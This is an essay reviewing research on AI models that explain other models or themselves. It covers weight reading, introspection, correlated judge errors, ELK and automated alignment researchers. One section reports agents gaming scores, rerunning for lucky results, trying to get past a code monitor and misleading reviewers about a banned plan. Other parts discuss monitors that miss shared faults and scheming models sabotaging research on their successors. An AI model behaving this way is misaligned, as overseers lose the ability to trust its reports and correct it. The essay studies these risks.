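For the Qwen edit, Astra could write Python programs and run the model a limited number of times. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the announcement goes straight from reading raw weights to the Qwen result, so readers will assume Astra used the same technique for both.

Astra noticed that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself. It wrote four pairs of texts to compare looping with normal reasoning and traced the fault to a pattern in the output of two layers. Part of the output of the neurons involved pushed the model towards repetition, so Astra subtracted that part from their output weights. According to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, the edit changed 131,072 output weights across 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19.

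The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%, which explains most of the gain. Before the edit, Qwen finished about 7% of its answers and got 7.9% right, so it must have been right nearly every time it finished. After the edit, it finished 67% and got 48% right. The edit let Qwen use mathematical ability it already had, as Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. The same approach raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

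The result was 48.1% when Astra could run the model 50 times, but only 14.1% when the limit was 25 runs. Maier found just one attempt at each limit, so nobody knows how much of the difference is luck. He also points out that the researchers didn't compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model samples its words.

### Could a skilled person have done it?

Takehi and colleagues say Astra's abilities go well past what they would expect from humans. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a good human researcher could do everything Astra did. In the game networks, each input corresponds to a square of the grid and has a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". With three lines of Python, he made heatmaps showing which squares matter for each label. In the Breakout heatmaps, the player appears as a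 horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle is. Going by the dimensions in his code, the first layer has 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 weights, so about 93% of the network connects directly to labelled squares. Astra's reasoning is ordinary, although it did the sums without a calculator, which no person could do.

Goedecke makes a similar point about Qwen. He says that to fix a looping model, he would write some looping and non-looping texts, find the weights responsible for the difference and trim them, as Astra did. He describes the loops as starting after 32,000 tokens, whereas Maier treats that number as the limit on an answer's length, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

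His reply barely weakens the labour claim, which requires models to do what skilled people do, but faster and more often. It counts against the more ambitious hope that models will be able to read networks for which no human method works. In the experiments whose results were checked, Astra used methods that people already had.

Weaker models can do some of this too, at least when the layout reveals so much. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same game prompts to an open model small enough to run on his laptop. It correctly named Pac-Man after 46 minutes, Breakout after 52 and Pong after 65, with confidence between 72% and 88%. It was still working on Freeway when he published. Model strength may still help with the wider set of tasks. Lex Toumbourou worked through similar examples later in November, and Downes (2026), in *Weight-Space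 Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, quotes him as finding Claude Fable 5.2 much better at them than Opus 5.5.

*What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) offers a possible explanation of how Astra reads weights. Eam and Skye gave Astra a picture's colour values as a list of numbers, without the picture's width or height, and it correctly guessed that the picture was the jack of spades. If Astra can arrange numbers into a picture internally, it could similarly see the maze in the weights of a Pac-Man network. This worries Eam and Skye because people monitoring Astra's written reasoning can't see so much of the work. Users of an explainer that reads weights this way have little means of checking how it reached its answer.

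### The gap in size

The largest open models are far bigger than any of the models in these studies. The largest version of Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, according to Unsloth's guide *Qwen3.8*, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Willison (2026). That Qwen3.8 model is about 140 million times the size of the game networks and 3,000 times the size of the Qwen model that Astra edited. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, also describes the work so far as limited to small networks or to edits of a few weights in larger ones.

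Reading weights as text can't close this gap, because the explainer can't take in all the weights at once. Even if each weight took up only one token, the small Qwen model would fill a 256,000-token context window, the size of Qwen3.8-27B's, about 3,000 times, and the largest one would fill it more than nine million times. For models of this size, the explainer has to write code and choose which weights to examine, as Astra did with Qwen, so its answer depends on choosing the right ones. Activation readers avoid this problem because a single activation is short enough to insert whole. Anthropic has already used its autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

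## Is a model best explained by a stronger model or by itself?

Many activation readers are trained copies of the models they explain. The bootstrapping argument relies instead on the explainer's capability, which implies that the most capable model available should explain every other model best. More capable explainers did better in OpenAI's 2023 neuron project, but they worked from passages of text, which any language model can read. An explainer that works from raw activations has to interpret numbers in a format the subject learned, and a copy of the subject may have an advantage because it starts with the same format.

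Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person knows directly but others have to infer from the person's face or words. For models, the term means an advantage in explaining themselves that outside models of equal or greater ability lack. If the advantage is large, developers could use their newest model to explain itself without waiting for a stronger one. They lose nothing by using an outside explainer if there is no such advantage, and they may have better reason to trust it.

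### Reading features

Li and colleagues trained several explainers to answer the same questions about one subject, Llama-3.1-8B. In the main task, the explainer receives a sparse autoencoder feature in place of a token and describes the text that activates that feature. Explainers whose activation format differs from the subject's also get a translation layer, a matrix of trainable weights that converts the subject's activations into their format.

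The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features that were not in the training data. A judge model compared each description with an existing reference label. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole activations, which mix many features, and scored these descriptions by how well they predicted activations on text. All scores are out of 100. Similarity measures how closely the explainer's activations match the subject's on the same text.

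| Explainer | Similarity to subject | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject's own copy) | same model | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70 | 21 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama is almost nine times the size of the subject, yet it did worse than the subject's trained copy, and much worse on whole activations. Even an untrained copy of the subject scored 43 on whole activations, counting the best of five attempts. The larger model's lighter form of training can't explain the gap, because the subject's trained copy did just as well with that kind of training.

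But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the subject's family, did about as well as the subject's own copy. The advantage apparently comes from having similar activations, and using the same model is just the surest way to get them. Results with different translation layers also support this. The 70B model's scores in the table come from a version whose translation layer the researchers had trained beforehand to match the two models' activations. When that layer started from random numbers, the same model scored only 64 on features and 13 on whole activations. The researchers didn't train a translation layer beforehand for Qwen, so its low scores are weak evidence about how well a model from another family could do with one.

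The explainer's ability still matters. When Li and colleagues repeated the feature test with Gemma-2-9B as the subject, its copy scored 43, while Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the same model with further training to follow instructions, scored 57. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34. Li and colleagues suggest that the Instruct model's extra skill outweighed its slightly lower similarity to the subject.

The reference labels are unreliable. A person checked 100 descriptions that the judge had marked as completely wrong, and only about 28% were plain mistakes by the explainer. In more than 40%, the problem was the reference label. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the reference label was about computing terms.

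Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, the subject's copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. This could matter for a newly trained model, since its developers would have few labels at first.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the result of activation patching. The explainer sees a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", an activation from a prompt about Rome, and where in the subject model that activation will be inserted. It then predicts whether the subject's answer will change, and to what. When the subject was Qwen3-8B, an explainer trained from a copy of Qwen got 64% exactly right and one trained from Llama-3.1-8B got 54%. When the subject was Llama, the Llama explainer got 49% and the Qwen explainer got 42%. Each model predicted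 itself better than the other model did, so a general difference in ability can't explain the result.

Much of this success didn't depend on reading the activation. When the researchers left it out of the explainer's input, Qwen's copy still got 60% right, more than Llama got with it. The prompt lists the possible answers, so a copy can get many right by sharing the subject's tendencies in choosing among them.

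In the last task, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the subject would have answered without the hint. With Qwen as the subject, a copy of Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. With Llama as the subject, a copy of Llama was right 64% of the time and Qwen 57%. A copy can answer the question as if the hint weren't there, while a different model has to guess which questions the subject would get wrong and which wrong answers it would give.

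Untrained models did very badly on these tasks. Without training, Qwen correctly answered 5% of the patching questions and 9% of the hint questions about itself. It rarely predicted that a hint would change its answer, although hints changed about two-thirds of its answers in the test. Developers therefore can't use whatever advantage a model has in explaining itself just by asking it questions.

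### Explaining an answer in words

Most people who want an explanation from a model do just ask, though. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the answers are any use. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short profiles from seven datasets. The model might read about a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would decide about a similar patient whose profile differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

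gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%.

An explanation could help the predictor without revealing anything about the model being explained, because any sensible discussion of heart disease might help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell for all five families, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. The drop was largest for GPT-5, from 35.9% to 31.7%, and smallest for Gemma 3, from 35.0% to 33.2%.

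These differences are statistically reliable but small. The substitute explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the original gain. If the predictor starts at 80% accuracy, an advantage of 3 percentage points in the gain means about six more correct predictions per thousand. The outside explainers also had a hard task, since each had matched the subject on only one answer. An outside explainer that studied hundreds of the subject's decisions might well close the gap.

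Part of the advantage may arise because a reasoning model can use its own written reasoning when it explains itself. Gemma 3, the only model family without such reasoning, still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The models explaining themselves also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

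### Self-knowledge or family resemblance?

The idea of testing a model against an outsider with the same evidence goes back to Binder and colleagues in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did, which suggested that it had information its behaviour didn't reveal.

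Later work has weakened that conclusion. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Studies also disagree about whether a model can identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. One study reported that a model could do this after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues found that the model's reports followed the style of the sentence, which an outsider could also read.

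*Would this change your answer?* repeated the comparison in August 2026 with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model both on claims about how its own answers would change if the prompt were different and on similar claims about the other model. Both kinds of training helped, and the outsider did as well as the model itself. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-explanation with almost the same pair. The difference in tasks may explain the difference in results, though nobody has shown that it does. Working out an answer without the hint rewards an explainer that shares the subject's mistakes, whereas an outsider can learn general patterns of behaviour.

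*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects to calling any of this introspection, because a model's advantage in reading its own activations follows from the architecture. The model already works in that format, while an outsider needs a translation. The objection is fair as a point about psychology, but it is mostly favorable to the bootstrapping argument, because if format is the obstacle, better translation could give outsiders the same advantage.

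Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes a middle position in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its own learned concepts, but that such results don't show any awareness of how they process information. He tests for awareness more directly by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model and asking whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the layer and strength that worked best. These successes are hard to explain as guesses from the text, which contains no trace of the concept, but the success rate is too low for the method to be of much use for inspecting a model.

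### Could a weaker model do it?

If similarity matters more than strength, an older and weaker model might be able to explain a newer one, provided the two represent things alike. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a post by tsogt on the forum LessWrong from 29 November 2026, argues that "weaker models can interpret larger models" because the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right.

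Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, summarises that hypothesis as the claim that networks trained on large and varied data tend to arrive at the same representations, because enough samples of reality fit only one geometry. He adds that the hypothesis is controversial and that a good deal of later work argues it doesn't always hold.

The best support comes from an experiment published four days before the post. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether one language model can use another's activations directly. They prompt one model, the recipient, with "The capital of Germany is". They take a second model's activation at the word "France", convert it, and put it where the recipient's activation for "Germany" was. If the recipient then answers "Paris", the transfer has worked. The conversion is simple:

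ẑ = μ_B + s · R (z − μ_A)

Here z is the donor's activation, and μ_A and μ_B are the donor's and recipient's average activations. R is a rotation (which may include a reflection), and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. The researchers calculated R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall.

Across 20 pairs of models, the transfer had a median success rate of 41%. Using the recipient's own "France" activation worked 55% of the time, so the converted activation did about three-quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations never worked more than 2.2% of the time. The method also worked from a stronger model to a weaker one. Activations from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 worked 38% of the time in the 1.5-billion version, compared with 63% for the smaller model's own activations.

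This shows that a small model can use some of a much larger one's activations, but using an activation to finish a sentence is easier than describing it. For this result, Cheng and colleagues also tested only facts that both models recalled, so it doesn't cover concepts that the weaker model lacks. In a further test, converted activations from the larger model retrieved 18% of the facts that the small model had stored in its weights but couldn't recall from its own activations, though the small model still had to have learned those facts.

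tsogt's post opens with a party game that illustrates the same difficulty. One player has to get a partner to guess a secret word using only 33 permitted words. Players can do this for words like "chocolate" or "salt", since the partner already has the concept and only needs to be pointed to it. It would be a poor way to teach someone quantum mechanics.

It is also unclear how quickly language models converge. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves that certain networks, trained to match two observations of the same scene, learn the same representation up to a rotation. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which the paper finds is a remarkably inefficient way to reach a shared representation. They come to resemble image models only at large scale. If agreement between language models also depends on scale, the small models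 that are easiest to trust may be the worst matched to the models they have to explain.

### Can a system describe itself completely?

An old worry about self-explanation is that it must be impossible in principle. A full description of a system would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Computer programs show that this is wrong. The following line of Python prints itself exactly:

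```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program stores a template of its own text in s, then prints the template with a copy of s filled into the gap. It uses the same text once as data and once as instructions, so there's no infinite regress. In the 1930s the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this result, which implies that any program can be rewritten to access its own code.

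Self-prediction does have a real limit. Suppose a model has to write down whether its reply will end in "red" or "blue", and then end the reply with the other colour:

| Prediction | What the model then writes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| red | blue | no |
| blue | red | no |

If the model follows the instruction, its prediction is wrong, however capable it is. But an outside observer can predict correctly if the model picks its words without randomness and doesn't see the observer's prediction. The observer can run a copy of the model, see that it writes "red" and then "blue", and predict "blue".

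The limit applies only when the output differs from the prediction no matter what the model predicts. If the model has to predict the number it will write, and then write the average of its prediction and 10, it can predict 10 and be right.

Neither fact settles whether models can usefully explain themselves. A model that printed all its weights would have described itself completely, but people would understand it no better than before. They need an account of what some part does, and it is hard to make one that is both short and accurate. The red-and-blue problem rarely arises, since interpreters explain one part at a time in a subject whose weights don't change. When a copy of Llama describes a feature for comparisons, the original Llama never reads the description, so the description can't change how the feature behaves. A problem would arise if the subject read its own explanation and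 acted differently as a result, but developers can avoid that by testing the explanation on a copy that hasn't seen it.

### Does training change what is explained?

A model has to be trained before it explains itself well, and training changes it. Li and colleagues therefore train a copy of the model to explain the original, which they leave unchanged. Researchers can then check the explanations against the original. But the trained copy is a slightly different model, and nobody has explained its workings.

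A developer who wanted the released model to explain itself would have to release the copy trained to give explanations, and explanations of the original might not fit that copy. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the mismatch need not be large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had undergone far more training than an explainer needs, yet it described the original model's features as well as the original's own copy did. Their lighter training method adds a small set of weights without changing the old ones, so a developer could turn the added weights on only for explanations.

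There is some evidence that training alters the mechanism in question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) cites a study by Atkinson and colleagues of models that report which features of an input mattered to their decisions. Training moved the reported information into earlier layers, where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use it. The reports improved partly because training had changed the model in a way that made it easier to report on. An accurate explanation of the trained model may therefore be a poor guide to the model before training.

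Li and colleagues also suggest training in the opposite direction, adjusting a model's behaviour until it matches its explanations. If a model claims to ignore a patient's sex but doesn't, this training would make the claim true. The model might be better as a result, but its earlier explanation would still have been wrong. Anyone using such training would need to keep a record of the old behaviour to know how far to trust the model's future explanations.

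### Models that teach people about themselves

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes explaining a model through conversation, rather than through the labels, predictions or paragraphs used in these experiments. The model would keep track of what the user already understands and adapt its next explanation accordingly. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. They imagine a version that could find the kind of position a player misjudges and set puzzles just beyond that player's ability.

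The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples. It concedes that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behaviours in a deceptive model. It recommends examining the model's internals directly when the stakes are high. Evaluation would also be difficult, because the user's replies are part of the method and no two conversations go the same way. The paper suggests measuring outcomes instead, such as whether developers debug a model faster.

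Its most interesting idea for safety is to combine the two approaches by questioning the model while disabling or amplifying its parts, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with new evidence as researchers produced it. But Lindsey's results suggest a problem. If an honest model overlooks most of the changes researchers make to its activations, its accounts will also conflict with the evidence, so researchers won't be able to tell from a contradiction alone whether a model is lying or has poor access to its own workings.

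## Why might the explainer be wrong or misleading?

An explainer can give a false explanation because it made a mistake or because it is lying, and the two problems need different remedies. It can also make a mistake that its checkers will miss because they would have made the same one.

If the explainer that labels a million features and gets 5% wrong is making honest errors, a person who checks 1,000 random labels will find about 50 mistakes, which is enough to estimate the error rate. Better examples or more attempts will then reduce it. If a second model does the checking and has the same blind spot as the explainer, it will approve the wrong labels however many it reads, so the developer needs a different kind of checker or an experiment on the subject model. If the explainer has a motive to mislead and falsifies a single label, a random check of 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance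 of including it. The developer then needs either a test that the explainer can't influence or an explainer with nothing to gain by lying.

Honest errors can also be harder to find than in this example. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that training on human approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

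### Checkers that miss the same faults

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same faults, they both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between:

share missed by both = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

Here m is the share that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

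*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated models' errors are when they judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 20% of faults would both miss about 13%.

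Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The correlation between leading models from different companies averaged 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

Larger panels of models also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The models had to judge how one sentence bears on another, which people often dispute, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Human annotators' errors were also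 correlated, though less strongly.

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of the errors models have in common, but nobody has shown how much of the overlap it explains. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. This is a problem for the bootstrapping argument because, as explainers improve, their remaining errors become harder for other strong models to catch.

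These studies tested judges of ordinary answers, and a scorer in interpretability usually has to meet a harder standard. Its predictions are compared with the subject's real activations, so agreeing with the explainer isn't enough. But a blind spot shared by the explainer and scorer can still affect which examples are tested. For example, a feature might respond to invented customer complaints but not to genuine ones. If the explainer labels it "customer complaints" and tests the label by writing some, the feature will fire on all of them because they are invented. A second model that writes its own examples will get the same result, and only a genuine complaint would reveal the mistake.

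### Do models prefer their own explanations?

Some researchers ask a judge model which of two explanations is better, and the judge might favour an explanation it wrote itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. All five favoured model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more.

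Other studies disagree about how much self-preference there is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known experiments and attributed about 90% of the measured effect to judges being unsure of the answer. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found some self-preference, at least on coding tasks, when all the outputs were highly familiar to the judge.

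Model judges' shared bias toward model-written prose looks like a bigger problem than each judge's bias toward its own output. A developer can avoid the second bias by using a rival's model as the judge, but that model will probably still favor model-written prose. The shared bias could distort any comparison of human and automatic explanations that relies on a model's preferences. It matters less when explanations are scored by how well they predict activations.

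Models also judge their own recent actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions. The models often gave better ratings to actions they had just taken than to the same actions in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Just telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. So a model shouldn't check an explanation in the same conversation where it wrote it. MAIA, the agent that studied image models, already avoided this by sending results to a fresh copy.

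### What the subject knows and what people believe

An explainer can learn to mislead people without planning to, if its training rewards it for telling them what they already believe. This is the central problem in the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues about the AI that guards a diamond. They call a reporter that passes on what the AI has worked out a "direct translator", and one that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe a "human simulator". People provide the training answers:

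| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| The diamond is safe, but glare hides it | safe | gone | gone |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | gone | safe | safe |

Whenever the person labelling the training data is wrong, training rewards the human simulator and penalises the direct translator. Removing the wrong answers from the data only makes the two reporters score equally.

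Christiano and colleagues argue that honest reporting may become harder as an AI becomes more capable. The direct translator has to connect the AI's concepts to human ones, and the connection can grow more complicated as the AI learns more. For example, an AI that represents a room as solid objects can easily report how many people are in it, but the translation is much longer if the AI represents the room as atoms or fields. The human simulator needs only a model of how a person thinks, which stays the same size however capable the AI becomes. If developers penalised complicated reporters in order to favour the direct translator, the penalty would therefore favour the human simulator once the AI was capable enough.

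Penalising slow reporters is more promising. The human simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would, while the direct translator can reuse what the AI has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that, with hard enough training questions, the penalty would favour honest reporting.

Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend heavily on the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits what people can see. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) say the difficulty lies in questions about facts hidden from the person asking.

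An explainer trained on people's ratings of its explanations can learn to give explanations that are convincing but wrong. Training it to predict activations avoids part of this problem, because people's beliefs don't affect how well the predictions match the activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders fall in between, because their training rewards plausibility at first and accurate reconstruction afterwards.

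### Anthropic's automated researchers

Language models can be instructed to write misleading labels that score well. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 provide some evidence on whether a model would do something similar without instructions. The agents in these studies worked on training models rather than explaining them, but they worked for a score, as an automated explainer would.

In April, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two the agents could close:

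gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct answers − teacher's result)

The score is the fraction of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach with correct training answers that the student actually closes. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct answers, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

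Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of the agents' two best methods on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best made the student worse on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system produced no significant improvement.

The agents also gamed the score. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and used the change in their score to work out the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The incentive to score well was enough to produce this behavior, even without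 a hidden goal.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

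This time the safeguards were stricter. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and monitors checked the code against both the rules and the description. Of 1,601 methods, the researchers flagged 39 as cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, in ten it copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The only kind of cheating that reached the top three on a leaderboard was a lucky rerun.

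A cheating rate of 2.4% is low, but it includes only the cases the monitoring caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the flagged cases, so any cheating it can't recognize would be missing from the count. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

One experiment comes close to a step in the bootstrapping chain. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's behaviour when a test can measure it. But the test measured only behaviour, so it couldn't rule out a hidden goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment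 Failures* (2026), one version of the paper on this experiment, warns that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### How errors add up along the chain

The trust claim holds only if each model's explanations give good reason to trust the next model. If each of ten such steps succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For the whole chain to succeed with probability 0.95, each step would need a probability of about 0.995. Nobody has measured the real probability for any step, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

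Checks at each step help a great deal, provided that developers who find a fault stop and fix it. The table assumes that each checker misses 20% of failed steps:

| Checks at each step | Undetected failures per step | Chance of none in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| One checker | 1% | 90% |
| Two that miss the same faults | 1% | 90% |
| Two with a correlation of 0.56 | 0.65% | 94% |
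| Two independent checkers | 0.2% | 98% |

The steps may not be independent either. If one flaw in the method would make every step fail, then either all ten fail or none does, and the chance that all ten succeed is 95%, the same as for a single step. But nine successes would then be little better evidence for the method than one. Once a scheming model has passed, it can also sabotage the research on its successors, which makes later steps less reliable.

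Evidence within a single step can be correlated too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a hypothetical agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is honest, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of honesty rise to 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1.

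In most sciences, later work corrects mistaken assumptions that everyone shares. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an ether, until experiments and then relativity persuaded them otherwise. The paper argues that alignment researchers can't count on such corrections, because a company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This argument is strong for verdicts on whole models but weak for labels on neurons, because a wrong label usually does no harm before someone corrects it.

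### Does anyone have to trust the explainer?

A developer can use explanations without trusting the model that wrote them, for example by keeping that model's job narrow. The small Llama that Transluce trained to label neurons sees examples for one neuron and writes a phrase, so it has little opportunity to plan a deception across many labels. This is only a partial safeguard. Christiano and colleagues' argument applies even to a reporter that answers only one question, because translating one human concept could still take more work than simulating a person if the subject is complicated enough.

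The explainer or its checker can also be weaker than the subject. A weak model is less able to deceive consistently, and its mistakes are less like those of a strong one. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average and small open models 34%. The reported correlations imply that a leading model and an open one would be wrong at the same time in about 5% of cases, roughly the same as two leading models from different companies. The open model is therefore about as good a second checker as another leading model, even though it is wrong three times as often. However, it would raise many more false alarms that someone has to investigate.

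A weak checker might also reject a correct explanation when the subject model has concepts that the checker lacks. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar problem with judge models, which underrate models more accurate than themselves because a judge marks a correct answer wrong if it would have got the question wrong itself.

An explainer can mislead by leaving something out, even if every prediction it makes comes true. The best reply to doubts about an explainer is that developers can test an explanation by experiment, whoever wrote it, but this only tests the claims the explanation contains.

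## What do automated tests of an explanation establish?

An explanation is checkable if people can test it without relying on the explainer's honesty. If a neuron's label is "place names", they can run the network on "Oslo" and "apple" and see whether the neuron fires only on "Oslo". Developers who rely on such tests have to trust the tests instead of the explainer. A false explanation can still pass if it is wrong only about cases that the test leaves out.

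Some tests catch many more mistakes than others. The weakest tests measure how well a label predicts activations on existing text. Stronger tests use new text written to prove the label wrong. The strongest tests change something inside the network and compare the result with what the explanation implies.

### Predicting activations

OpenAI's 2023 scores for GPT-2 compared predicted and real activations on ten passages per neuron: the five that activated it most and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues, gives an example of what this can miss. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score will probably suffer only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a share p of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

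1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance is about 0.5%, so the false label could get a perfect score nearly every time.

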